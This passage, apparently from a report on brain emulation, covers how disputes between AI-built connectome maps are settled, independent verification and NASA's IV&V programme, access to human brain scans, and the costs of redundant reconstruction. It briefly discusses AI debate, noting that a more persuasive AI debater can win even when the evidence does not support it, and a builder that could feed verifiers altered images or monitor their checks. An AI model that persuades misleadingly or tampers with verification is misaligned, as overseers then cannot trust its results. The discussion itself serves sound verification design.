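If the images still leave doubt, a barcode or an X-ray image of the same tissue may settle the disagreement. To catch large missing or extra branches, Hemibrain proofreaders also compared their reconstructed neurons with light-microscope images from other flies and with neurons of the same type. This works less well for a human brain, whose neurons have no known counterparts in other people.

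Finally, the adjudicator records a decision, or that there is none. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses a version of this rule for translated medical questions. An edit needed ten votes from three families of AI models, because individual judges agreed only weakly on borderline cases. A question with a confirmed fault kept the label "disputed" if no edit won enough votes. A brain map needs a similar label, because a connection settled by a forced choice would later look as certain as any other.

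### How two fly projects made their decisions

The hemibrain team let its software join fragments aggressively. This raised the expected length of a traced run from 163 to 585 micrometres, but it left 27.6 percent of the fibre length in objects with at least one merge error. People then checked each supposed neuron for an unusual shape and marked points that should belong to different cells, and the software recut the object interactively. They scheduled the more complicated cases for another check and repeated the process until few merge errors remained. They waited until then to assemble the large pieces into neurons and attach small fragments.

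In FlyWire, by contrast, many people edited one shared map. Research groups first corrected the neurons that interested them, and then central teams at Princeton and Cambridge proofread most of the rest, with help from volunteers. Li and colleagues put the total at about three million edits. The map is still open to correction, and the team publishes numbered versions so that researchers can repeat earlier analyses even after a later proofreader reverses a decision.

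To test the result, the FlyWire team proofread 826 neurons again. The existing versions matched the new ones with an F-score of 99.2 percent, measured by volume. Volume is a generous measure because most of the receiving sides of synapses lie on thin twigs with little volume, and 55 percent of the receiving sides in FlyWire belonged to no proofread neuron. The proofreaders also started from finished neurons. Two builders that each start from the images would probably disagree more often.

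### Votes, records and experts

A majority vote is the easiest way to settle a dispute, but it can be badly wrong if the builders are related. Suppose that a slice is missing and a fibre continues across the gap. Builders 1, 2 and 3 come from one AI model and have learned to treat a wide gap as the end of a fibre. Builder 4, which was trained differently, correctly joins the two pieces but is outvoted three to one.

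Such a majority can be weak evidence even when nobody knows who is right. Suppose each builder errs on 10 percent of such decisions, and a join and a gap are equally likely beforehand. If all four erred independently, a three-to-one majority would be right 98.8 percent of the time. Now suppose a shared flaw makes the three related builders err together on 8 percent of decisions, and independent errors bring each one's total to 10 percent. When those three agree against builder 4, they are right only 54 percent of the time. If builder 4 errs on only 5 percent of decisions, it is more likely to be right than the other three.

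Giving each family of models one vote helps, although leading models from different companies also share many errors. Another option is to weight each builder by its record. If builder $i$ errs at a rate $e_i$, its vote gets the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}$$

and the answer with the larger total wins. A builder that errs 1 percent of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one that errs 10 percent of the time gets 2.2, so one excellent builder narrowly outweighs two good ones. This is the best possible rule if the builders err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. It doesn't correct for related builders, though, and a single overall record can mislead, since a builder that traces thick fibres well may be poor at twigs.

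The records also have to come from cases with known answers. If the laboratory scored each builder by how often it agreed with the majority, builders 1, 2 and 3 would have excellent records, and builder 4 would lose influence every time it was right and the others were wrong.

A builder's confidence in a particular answer can be more informative than its average accuracy. Scheffer and colleagues ran two synapse detectors on the hemibrain. They kept the synapses that either detector reported with high confidence, which recovered more real ones, and removed those in which both had low confidence, which reduced false detections. A simple vote could not have settled cases where only one detector reported a synapse.

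The usual last resort is to have an expert decide. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a study of fact-checking in peer review, draws on a collection in which two people label each paper independently and an experienced reviewer resolves their disagreements, so the expert's time is used only where it is needed. But experts make mistakes. According to Scheffer and colleagues, human proofreaders typically reach a precision and recall of about 0.9 for the sending side of a fly synapse, but only 0.8 when the receiving side is included.

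Treating experts as the standard can also hide what an AI system contributes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested AI models as auditors. In one case, all five models noticed that a reference solution dropped two samples, although the instructions did not mention doing so. The expert reviewers had not flagged this, perhaps because the solution's author had a good reason for it, so the scoring counted the models' finding as a disagreement with the experts. A laboratory that compares AI adjudicators with experts should re-examine cases where several unrelated models contradict the expert.

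### Keeping more than one answer

Sometimes a laboratory should leave a dispute open and build emulations both ways. With $n$ undecided yes-or-no questions there are $2^n$ possible wirings, more than a billion at $n = 30$, so the laboratory would have to sample. It could build 100 emulations and, for each one, draw the answer to every question at random according to its probability. If an adjudicator thinks a join is 70 percent likely to be real, about 70 of the emulations would include it. Answers that depend on each other have to be drawn together, or the sample will contain impossible neurons.

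If all 100 emulations behave alike, the open questions make little difference to the behaviour tested. If 30 of them respond differently to some stimulus, the laboratory can look for a disputed answer that those 30 share and investigate it further.

The answers should be sampled rather than averaged, because an average can describe a neuron that no builder proposed. FlyWire's software predicts a transmitter at each synapse, and the team pools these predictions to assign one to the whole neuron. Suppose the pooled evidence makes a neuron 70 percent likely to be inhibitory and 30 percent likely to be excitatory. Counting excitation as +1 and inhibition as −1, the average is −0.4, which would make the neuron weakly inhibitory. Always using the likelier sign is better, but it discards the doubt and would be wrong for three such neurons in ten. Sampling makes the neuron fully inhibitory in about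 70 percent of the samples and fully excitatory in the rest.

This approach requires many more runs, and each version of a human emulation might be a person. A laboratory would therefore want to settle as many important disputes as it could before running anything.

### Which disputes to settle first

Even if two maps of a human brain disagreed only once for each of its 86 billion neurons, settling the disagreements by hand at one per minute would take about 700,000 working years. Checking the hemibrain's 60 million predicted connections by hand, at 1,000 per person per day, would have taken more than 230 working years, so the hemibrain team left most synapses to software. When its proofreaders attached loose fragments, they started with those that would change the connectivity most.

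A laboratory can rank disputes by the expected benefit of an hour's work on each:

$$V = \frac{\min(p,\,1-p)\times L}{c}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the disputed join is real, $L$ is the harm a wrong answer would do, and $c$ is the time needed to settle the dispute. The smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ is the chance that the current best guess is wrong. Suppose we measure harm in misplaced synapses and every dispute takes equally long to settle. A dispute with even odds over a branch with 2,000 synapses scores 1,000, and one over a twig with three synapses scores 1.5. A dispute over a join that is 99 percent certain but carries 50,000 synapses scores 500, so it should be settled well before the one over the twig.

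The regions a team prioritises tend to be more complete in the finished map. Scheffer and colleagues gave special attention to the mushroom bodies and the navigation centre. In the ellipsoid body, which is part of that centre, both cells were identified for 81 percent of receiving sites, compared with 19 percent in the lateral horn. Some of this gap arose because the first segmentation worked better in some regions than in others. An analysis of the lateral horn would rest on much less evidence than an analysis of the ellipsoid body from the same connectome.

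The number of synapses in dispute is only a rough guide to how much harm a wrong answer would do, since a few synapses onto a command neuron may matter more than thousands elsewhere. It would be better to run the emulation with each answer and measure how much its activity changes, but this works only if the emulation is already roughly right. In the sugar test on Loihi chips, only about 0.3 percent of the fly model's neurons were active. Most disputes among the silent neurons would have had no effect on activity and so been ranked last, even if some of those neurons were silent because of a mistake in the map.

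Testing disputes one at a time can also understate their importance, for example when either of two disputed inputs is enough to make a neuron fire. The laboratory should therefore test disputes in groups as well as singly, recalculate the ranking after each batch of corrections, and vary the stimuli so that different circuits become active. It should also check some disputes chosen at random. If the provisional answer proves wrong in 120 of 1,000 randomly chosen low-ranked disputes, the laboratory can estimate that about 12 percent of the answers it planned to leave alone are wrong.

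### AI judges

People could settle only a tiny fraction of the disputes over a human brain, so AI systems would have to judge the rest. They are already good at some of this work. Li and colleagues trained models that did well on split and merge errors, and they also tested models on synapses. After training on a few thousand examples, the best model for each task could tell whether a marked spot was a synapse with 85.5 percent accuracy in fly tissue and 93.5 percent in mouse tissue. Accuracy at identifying the sending side was 91 percent in fly tissue and 94.5 percent in mouse tissue.

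Without training on the task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored about 60 percent at judging whether a spot in fly tissue was a synapse, where guessing would score 50. Many of the open models gave the same answer for every image. If a model that always answers "yes" were used to settle a disagreement, it would side with whichever builder reported the synapse.

Real disputes would be harder to settle than the examples in this test, because Li and colleagues took their false fly examples from random places at least 600 nanometres from any annotated synapse. That excludes most of the dark patches beside real synapses that builders might argue about. The fly labels also came from the CREMI cubes. If two builders' models and the judging model were all trained on those cubes, the judging model may confidently favour a mistake it learned from them.

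Other disputes depend more on judgement than on images, such as whether a builder was right to leave out gap junctions. The evidence for using AI judges is much weaker there. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. They estimated that human experts would be right 77 percent of the time on the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 percent, and the weakest about 41. Guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent on that many pairs, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance, and no other model's score was clearly different from chance.

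Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. An adjudicating model should therefore see each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order should not count. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question shown with them. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

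These results carry over only partly to brain maps. The right answers in *TASTE* were the preferences of people who often disagreed, whereas whether a fibre continues across a gap is a matter of fact. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong version argued that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

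Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts and used computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently. If this skill carries over to neuroscience, an AI judge may be more useful for proposing a measurement that would distinguish between two builders' answers than for choosing one itself.

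### Letting the builders argue

The builders could also debate in front of a judge, each pointing to the evidence for its own answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei tried a simple form of this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), using images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels from an image identified the digit 59 percent of the time. When two AI debaters chose the six pixels, each trying to make the program pick a different digit, accuracy rose to 89 percent. A debate about a brain scan could work similarly, with one builder showing the slice where a membrane appears and the other showing that the membrane is a fold.

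Debate can help a judge find the important part of a huge scan, but it cannot recover data from a slice that the laboratory lost. If the images support both answers equally, the more persuasive builder may win. The judge must therefore be able to answer "undecidable", and the laboratory should test the whole procedure on disputes with known answers.

Evidence from people suggests that discussion should not count as proof either. In TASTE, researchers discussed the proposals in pairs. Their preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside the pair 53 percent of the time before discussion and 49 percent after, which is not clearly different. Among judgements held with strong confidence, however, agreement was 59 percent before and 68 percent after. Comparing their preferences with those of outside colleagues was a good precaution, because two people can easily talk each other into the same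 mistake.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Even a perfect judge can correct only the errors that cause a disagreement. In the earlier example of hard and easy places, two builders each made 10,000 mistakes in a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3,200 of those mistakes were shared. The other 6,800 from each builder produce 13,600 disputes. A perfect judge would settle all of these correctly, leaving 3,200 errors in the map. A judge that was right 90 percent of the time would leave 4,560. At that accuracy or better, most of the remaining errors are shared mistakes that never reach the judge.

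The laboratory mixes in places where the builders agreed to keep annotators blind, and checking these places can also expose some of these errors. In this example, a random sample of 10,000 agreed decisions would contain about 32 shared mistakes. If the new annotators find 20 of them, the laboratory learns that the builders share mistakes and perhaps what kind of place to search next. The annotators will not find a false join where the stain failed. A barcode might expose that join, but only if the laboratory checks a place where every builder agreed.

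## Open scan data and outside verification

An outsider who can examine the same data may easily spot an error that every builder makes. Connectomics teams publish their scans and maps so that outsiders can examine them. Safety engineers instead make an outside body responsible for checking the developer's work. Both approaches have a track record, but both would need changes before anyone could rely on them for an emulation of a person.

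### How a community corrected FlyWire

FlyWire depended on open data from the start. Davi Bock and colleagues released the images in 2018, and a team led from Princeton soon began letting any fruit fly researcher correct its automatic segmentation. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, people from more than 50 laboratories joined, and more than 200 of them made over 100 edits each. The finished version took 3,013,513 edits. The team timed about 29,000 proofreading tasks, calculated an average of 79 seconds per edit, and used that average to estimate the total work at 33 person-years.

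The team also invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons, to help as volunteers, and those who joined went on to write their own guide to cell types. Paid proofreaders did most of the work. They each practised on more than 200 cells on average before editing the real map, and the team scored the practice against known answers. This training probably made them more accurate, but it may also have made their remaining mistakes more alike.

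Outsiders contributed specialist knowledge that the core team lacked. Three members of the consortium warned that the scan seemed to be mirrored, because the wrong cell types connected to the asymmetric body. Ordinary proofreading was unlikely to expose this fault. Researchers also attached 133,700 labels to 114,209 neurons. Many cells received several labels, and resolving the conflicts made the classification more accurate.

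The map kept changing after its first release. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used a public version with 127,978 neurons, and the next version had 139,255. Some gaps are too large for a community to close. Raising the share of receiving sites attached to a neuron from 44.7 to 50 percent would mean proofreading another 700,000 fragments, which would take nearly eight person-years at 79 seconds each.

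### The mouse and human samples

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, from a project called MICrONS, and the human sample, known as H01, are also public. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the mouse data, which, unlike FlyWire and H01, include recordings of neural activity from the same animal. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how researchers measured the responses of more than 70,000 of the tissue's excitatory neurons to videos before cutting it. Outsiders can therefore compare the wiring with the cells' activity in the living animal.

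These two maps have received much less correction for their size than FlyWire. *CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes the editing system that all three projects use. By then, more than 500 people had made over four million edits in five published data sets. At least three million of those edits were in FlyWire, although the mouse data set is 67 times as large. Publishing a map does not guarantee that people will correct it. FlyWire had dozens of laboratories that were already interested in particular neurons, as well as money for professional teams.

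Outsiders who trust a partly corrected map can draw seriously wrong conclusions. In the original mouse segmentation, more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons seemed to share four or more synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that an automatic proofreading program identified about 97 percent of these as merge errors. An object containing several fused axons will often appear to contact the same cell repeatedly, so a search for unusually strong connections mostly finds merge errors.

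A closed team can also finish a large map. Berg and colleagues report that 29 expert proofreaders corrected the map of the male fly's nervous system in three years. But *Eyewire II*, a mouse retina project shared by more than 30 laboratories, describes its task as infeasible for one laboratory, partly because the work needs so many kinds of expertise.

### Images, segmentations and edit histories

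A laboratory can release its raw images, its segmentation, its edit history, or any combination of these. They support different checks.

| Release | What outsiders can do | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | build a separate map; look for damaged or misaligned slices | see how the builder made its decisions |
| Segmentation | study the map; look for impossible cells | confirm a doubtful join without the images |
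| Edit history | find joins that people changed; restore earlier versions | find errors that nobody noticed |

Independent reconstruction requires raw images. Because Bock's group had released its images, Google could make a separate segmentation of the same brain, and Buhmann's group could search it for synapses. Ideally, a laboratory would release the unaligned images from the microscope, since an aligned stack contains any mistakes the alignment program made.

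People who start from a released segmentation inherit some of its errors. CAVE divides the segmentation into small pieces called supervoxels and records which pieces belong together. A proofreader can join two fragments by adding a link between pieces, or split a cell by marking points on both sides of the error so that a program can find the links to cut. If a single piece contains parts of two cells, cutting the links around it cannot separate them.

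An AI builder could supply its own edit history by logging every join, its confidence in that join, and the alternatives it rejected. Outsiders could then recheck the least certain joins first, but the log would not reveal wrong joins that the builder was confident about.

### Why one shared map gives no second answer

FlyWire's contributors all edited the same map, so when one person fixed a bad join, nobody else had to repeat the work. But the current map shows only one reconstruction at each location. Later proofreaders see the earlier decision before they make their own, and those who check a join and agree with it may leave no record.

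This makes it hard to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one proofreader corrects 80 errors in a shared map, and a second then corrects another 16. The map may have started with 100 errors, with each person catching 80 percent of those present, which leaves 4. It could also have started with 400, with the first person catching 20 percent and the second catching 5 percent of the rest, which leaves 304. The edit history would be the same in both cases.

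Giving each proofreader a separate copy would distinguish the two cases. With 100 errors, the second proofreader would find 80, of which 64 would also be on the first proofreader's list. With 400 errors, the second would find 20, of which 4 would also be on the first's list. Capture-recapture would give the right total in both cases if the two proofreaders missed errors independently.

In its final review, FlyWire mixed the 826 randomly chosen neurons with 3,106 others that needed review, so the reviewers didn't know which ones would be used to measure quality. But they still started from the existing reconstructions.

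Keeping separate maps would need little new technology. FlyWire already has a complete second copy, the Sandbox, where newcomers practise. Two groups could correct separate copies, compare them, and combine the results. Starting from separate segmentations would be better still, because the groups would not inherit the same early mistakes.

The FlyWire team argues for sharing results while work continues, citing the Human Genome Project's rule of releasing sequences daily. But once a brain map is public, an AI builder may train on it, and its agreement with that map is then much weaker evidence. A laboratory that wants several independent maps could release the images immediately but hold back every map until all the builders have submitted theirs.

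### Independence as engineers define it

Open data allows people to look for errors but obliges nobody to do so. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) gives a particular organisation that duty. Verification checks that a product matches its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. In its standard 1012, IEEE (2005), a professional body for engineers, defines the required independence in three parts. (The current edition, from IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.)

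Technical independence means that the verifiers did not help develop the product and that they form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own analysis tools where they can. If they must share a tool with the developer, they first test whether it could hide errors in the product.

Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the verifiers' budget, so it cannot cut off their funding over unwelcome findings.

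Some verification arrangements are only partly independent. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes companies that check their own software with a team under different managers. Such a team can overlook the same things as the developers because both work in the same corporate culture. For its Trident submarines, the US Navy had one naval laboratory write the software and another verify it.

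Distance from the development team also has a drawback. The Air Force told the same committee that the further away verifiers were, the longer their findings took to arrive. Slow findings are acceptable for a finished brain map, but they may come too late for a scan in progress. When FlyWire's images turned out to be mirrored, technical problems prevented the team from flipping them, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Verifiers of an emulation should therefore be present from the first test images.

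### NASA's record

NASA set up its Independent Verification and Validation programme after the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Reviewers had found that the company that developed the Space Shuttle's software was also verifying it, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014).

The programme finds problems. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied 22 versions of the Shuttle software and reaffirmed the value of independent checking. In NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More*, the programme reports closing 26 high-priority risks that affected 15 projects in fiscal year 2022. Its overall benefit is much less certain. A 2008 NASA study found estimated returns of 1.5 to 12 times the cost and no common way to calculate them. *Rocket science and big money* criticises a far larger NASA claim of 83 to 1, which the agency multiplied by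 a year's spending to announce a benefit of $1.6 billion. Verifiers, like developers, have a reason to make their own work look good, and nobody can tell from a list of the faults they caught how many they missed.

The software checks on TDRS-K, a NASA communications satellite, were only partly independent. NASA identified the software as a candidate for independent verification and validation (IV&V) in 2009 but lacked the money. The project instead arranged extra checks by people who were technically independent of the developers, but not managerially or financially independent. After launch, the software let noise from a gyroscope interfere with the satellite's orbit operations, and controllers had to send up a correction. The Inspector General acknowledged that full IV&V might not have caught the fault. In fiscal year 2014, NASA could fund IV&V for only 13 of the 17 projects it had selected,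 and the four left out included TDRS-L, another satellite in the series.

Verifiers also need to know what there is to verify. An earlier audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the agency had not given its IV&V centre a complete list of software projects. And financial independence from a project does not protect verifiers from whoever funds them both. Beard (2025), in *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*, reported a White House proposal to reduce the centre's budget from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. (In August 2026 the centre swore in 51 new employees, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026).)

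### Verifiers that depend on the builder

People could read only a tiny part of an AI-built map, so its verifiers would need AI systems of their own. NASA's assurance staff already use generative AI to extract software hazards from the records of several space programmes (NASA, 2026).

Separate ownership is a poor guide to technical independence. If a builder and a verifier rent the same model, they may miss the same faint membranes even though they share no staff, money or managers. Using different suppliers helps only insofar as their models make different errors, and leading models often make the same ones.

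IEEE's rule about shared tools would apply here, but it would be risky to rely on the standard's testing exemption for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use. A popular AI model might qualify, but millions of successful conversations would be little evidence that it can detect bad joins in a brain scan. The verifier should test each model on planted errors and on tissue whose correct reconstruction is known, and measure which errors it shares with the builder's model.

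Managerial independence requires the verifier to choose where to look. Suppose a tenth of a map has 20 errors per millimetre of fibre and the rest has 1. A verifier who samples the whole map at random will measure about 2.9 errors per millimetre, but one who sees only the regions the builder offers might measure 1. The verifier also needs permission to publish an unfavourable result.

Relying on the builder's computers can undermine outside verification. A builder that hosts the scan could supply altered images, delay inconvenient requests, or track which parts of the scan the verifier examines. If the builder's parent company supplies the verifier's AI model, it might also learn which parts are being examined from the model's inputs. The verifier should therefore get the scan from the laboratory that made it and run its models on computers that the builder cannot monitor.

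The laboratory can also publish a cryptographic hash of each image as it leaves the microscope. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel will almost certainly change it. Anyone with a copy can recalculate the code and confirm that the image is the original. This would expose later tampering but not a fault in the imaging itself, so FlyWire's mirrored images would have passed the check.

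It is harder to keep a verifier financially independent when few companies can do the work. A verifier that earns most of its income from one builder has a reason to please that builder, even if its contract guarantees the fee. The customer or a regulator could collect the money in advance, choose the verifier, and pay it the same amount whatever the verdict. Whoever chooses the verifier should also check whether the builder's investors own it or supply its computing power.

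### When the scan is of a person

Publishing a scan of a fly's brain harms nobody's privacy. H01, a sample that surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy, raises few concerns about exposing memories because it is less than a millionth of a human brain. But a scan of a whole human brain good enough for a faithful emulation would contain the person's memories if memories depend on the connections between neurons. Linssen and Koene take this view and warn that missing synapses could erase or distort memories.

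Removing the person's name would not make such a scan anonymous, because the memories in it could identify them. Blurring the connections would protect the memories but destroy what the verifiers need to check. The scan could also expose secrets that relatives, friends or patients had shared with that person, and none of them would have consented to its release. Worse, someone could use a public scan to build and run copies of the person. Nobody can do this today, but a published scan would still be available when someone could.

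The case for full release is still serious. Nobody could have predicted that specialists in one small, asymmetrical structure would notice that FlyWire's images were mirrored. A short list of approved verifiers might not include the right specialist, and whoever draws up the list could favour friendly verifiers. A public scan would also let other people check an emulation even if its builder and every official verifier shared an interest in declaring it sound.

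If a scan of a human brain were fully released, many people could browse it online, but only the largest companies and governments, which are also best able to misuse it, could store a copy and build a second map from it. By Dorkenwald and colleagues' figures, the raw images of a cubic millimetre take up about a petabyte, so those of a human brain would take up more than a million petabytes.

Under controlled access, several verifiers could run their own models on the complete scan at a secure site and take away error reports, but not images or wiring. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* is a mild precedent, since outsiders need permission to proofread its data. The site's operator should be independent of the builder, or the builder would again control what the verifiers can see.

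Adding verifiers makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault, but also that someone will leak the scan. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five verifiers and 40 percent with fifty. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing an obscure fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 41 percent with five and 99.5 percent with fifty. Choosing five verifiers with different expertise and different AI models should improve detection without increasing the risk of a leak.

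Controlled access seems the better choice for a whole human brain, because mistakes in a verification scheme can be corrected but a public release cannot be undone. The laboratory could still publish its software, its imaging records and its builders' results on animal tissue. It could also publish a version of the scan too coarse to show individual synapses but perhaps detailed enough for an outside anatomist to notice mirrored or misplaced sections.

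The person should decide before death who may see the scan, and should be able to name at least one verifier whom the builder cannot reject. If the emulation is a person, it too will have a claim to decide this, but nobody can ask it until it is running. If access is controlled, it could then refuse any further use of the scan.

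## What redundant reconstruction costs for a mouse and a human brain

Someone has to pay for a second map, whether an outside verifier builds it or the laboratory hires several builders from the start. A laboratory preserves, slices and images a brain only once, but every builder has to segment the images, find the synapses, correct the errors and run the finished model. If the shared work costs $F$ and each builder costs $R$, then $n$ builders cost

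$$F + nR$$

For mammals, $R$ has so far been much larger than $F$ because of human proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts a cost breakdown for one mouse brain from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British medical charity Wellcome. Imaging would cost $300 million, alignment and segmentation $800 million, and proofreading between $7 billion and $21 billion. On these figures, adding a second builder would nearly double the total cost, even though both would use the same scan.

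Alignment could go on either side of the formula. Doing it once saves money, but then every builder inherits the same misalignments.

Schons expects the first mouse map to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and maps of other mouse brains to cost only tens of millions after that, because the microscopes will already be paid for. A second builder working on the same brain also saves the cost of new images.

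### Imaging and storage

| | Male fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,700 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | under 0.1 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images | 0.16 petabytes | about 800 petabytes | about 1.9 million petabytes |
| Imaging | 13 months, 7 machines | 1 year, 200 microscopes | 10 years, 49,000 microscopes |
| Proofreading with 2025 methods | 44 person-years (actual) | 100,000 to 1.4 million person-years | 1.7 billion person-years |

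The fly's images contain 160 trillion voxels, according to Huang and colleagues, and the table counts one byte for each. The mouse and human figures are scaled up from the 1.6 petabytes that The New York Times (2025) reported for the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The totals would fall to 86 petabytes for a mouse and 206,000 petabytes for a human with the coarser voxels, 18 nanometres wide, that Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) assume in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*.

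The imaging times are based on a microscope at Princeton that costs about $500,000. Four of them, running 65 percent of the time, should image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that rate, $100 million worth of microscopes could image a mouse brain in about a year. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take $24 billion worth, not including buildings, staff or repairs. Collins and colleagues calculate that slicing a mouse brain would take 8.6 years with one automated machine of a recent design.

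At the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte, disks for the raw images would cost about $9 million for a mouse and $21 billion for a human. Renting cloud storage would cost much more, over $1 billion for one mouse brain by Payne's estimate. The human images would fill about an eighth of the world's digital storage, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 16 zettabytes (16 million petabytes) in 2025.

Storage is a one-time cost only if all the builders work from one copy, and it recurs for each verifier that keeps its own to prevent a builder from tampering with the images. Compression would make separate copies affordable. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks electron-microscope images 128-fold without harming later reconstruction, which would bring a human copy down to about $165 million. But if the laboratory compresses the images before anyone reads them, any detail lost in compression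 is lost to every builder, so the laboratory should keep some of the originals for checking.

### The price of another proofreading pass

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that correcting the local axon branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common large cell in the mouse cortex, takes about 40 hours. At $10 an hour for outsourced labour, that is $400 per neuron. A summary of their project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost of mapping falling toward $1 per neuron by 2030 and sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The table multiplies the $400 and $1 prices by the number of neurons in each brain.

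| Builders | Mouse at $400 | Mouse at $1 | Human at $400 | Human at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28 billion | $70 million | $34 trillion | $86 billion |
| 2 | $56 billion | $140 million | $69 trillion | $172 billion |
| 3 | $84 billion | $210 million | $103 trillion | $258 billion |

At $400 per neuron, three human passes would cost nearly as much as the world economy produces in a year. At $1 per neuron, three mouse passes would cost well under the $1 billion threshold, but even two human passes would exceed a $100 billion budget. If microscopes took $24 billion of that budget, the rest would cover three builders only if each charged less than 30 cents per neuron.

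The figure of $400 per neuron is rough. It omits axons' long-distance branches, so it may be too low for many cortical cells. But it is probably far too high for most human neurons, since about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small. If cerebellar neurons cost $40 each and the rest cost $400, one pass over a human brain would cost about $10 trillion instead of $34 trillion.

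Wellcome's estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse brain is similar to the $28 billion above, but it assumes far less labour at a higher cost per person-year. Wellcome expected about 100,000 person-years, which implies a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 for each. The $28 billion figure assumes 40 hours per neuron, or 1.4 million person-years, at the outsourced rate of $20,000 per person-year.

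### How far automation has cut the price

The largest saving comes from Google's PATHFINDER, which reportedly raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse tissue, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 working years.

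A result from April 2026 implies nearly the same total. Januszewski and Rieger calculated that the 4.4 percent cut in errors from training with synthetic neurons would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. The full job would therefore have taken about 3,600 person-years before the improvement and 3,400 after it. (Both figures describe the same Google system, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

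At $10 an hour, 3,400 person-years cost $68 million, or almost exactly $1 per neuron. At the wages implied by Wellcome's estimate, the same work would cost $3 to $10 per neuron. A human brain would cost more per neuron because it has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain but only 1,200 times as many neurons. At the speed Schons gives, a human brain would take nearly nine million person-years and, at $10 an hour, cost about $180 billion, or $2 per neuron.

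Collins and colleagues cite a similar saving for another program, RoboEM. Its developers estimated that its computing cost 1/400 as much as paying people to annotate equally accurately. That saving would apply only to the kinds of correction that RoboEM makes.

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain at these prices. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain wrote that even a fruit fly brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

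If the savings hold up, redundancy will become a much smaller part of the bill. Suppose a mouse scan costs $300 million, proofreading costs $70 million, and segmentation falls to $80 million, the low end of the 10- to 100-fold saving that Payne expects. The total would then be $450 million with one builder and $750 million with three. The two extra builders would add two-thirds to the cost instead of nearly tripling it.

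The laboratory would also have to settle the builders' disagreements. If each neuron produced one dispute that took a minute to settle, paying people $10 an hour to do it would cost about $14 billion for a human brain. That is negligible compared with a $34 trillion proofreading pass, but it would add a sixth to the cost of a second builder at $1 per neuron.

### Running the finished models

Each builder also needs computers to run its emulation. Schons estimated in 2026 that the simplest neuron models would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs) for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human one. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, an hour of computing costs $40 for the mouse and $40,000 for the human. These costs recur with every test, and chaotic emulations need many runs.

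The cost of disturbing every neuron in turn rises with the square of the number of neurons, because a larger brain needs more tests and each test needs more processors. Silencing each neuron for one simulated second, in an emulation that runs in real time, would cost about $800,000 for a mouse and nearly $1 trillion for a human. A laboratory could therefore afford to test every neuron in several mouse emulations, but would have to choose a sample in a human one.

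### Reconstructing a random sample again

Checking a sample is by far the cheapest use of a second builder. Suppose the laboratory picks $n$ neurons at random, has someone reconstruct them again from the images, and finds no errors in the first map. With 95 percent confidence, the error rate in the whole map is then below

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Neurons checked, no errors found | Error rate ruled out | Mouse neurons that could still be wrong | Human neurons that could still be wrong | Cost at $400 each |
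|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 1% | 700,000 | 860 million | $120,000 |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 70,000 | 86 million | $1.2 million |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% | 7,000 | 8.6 million | $12 million |
| 300,000 | above 0.001% | 700 | 860,000 | $120 million |

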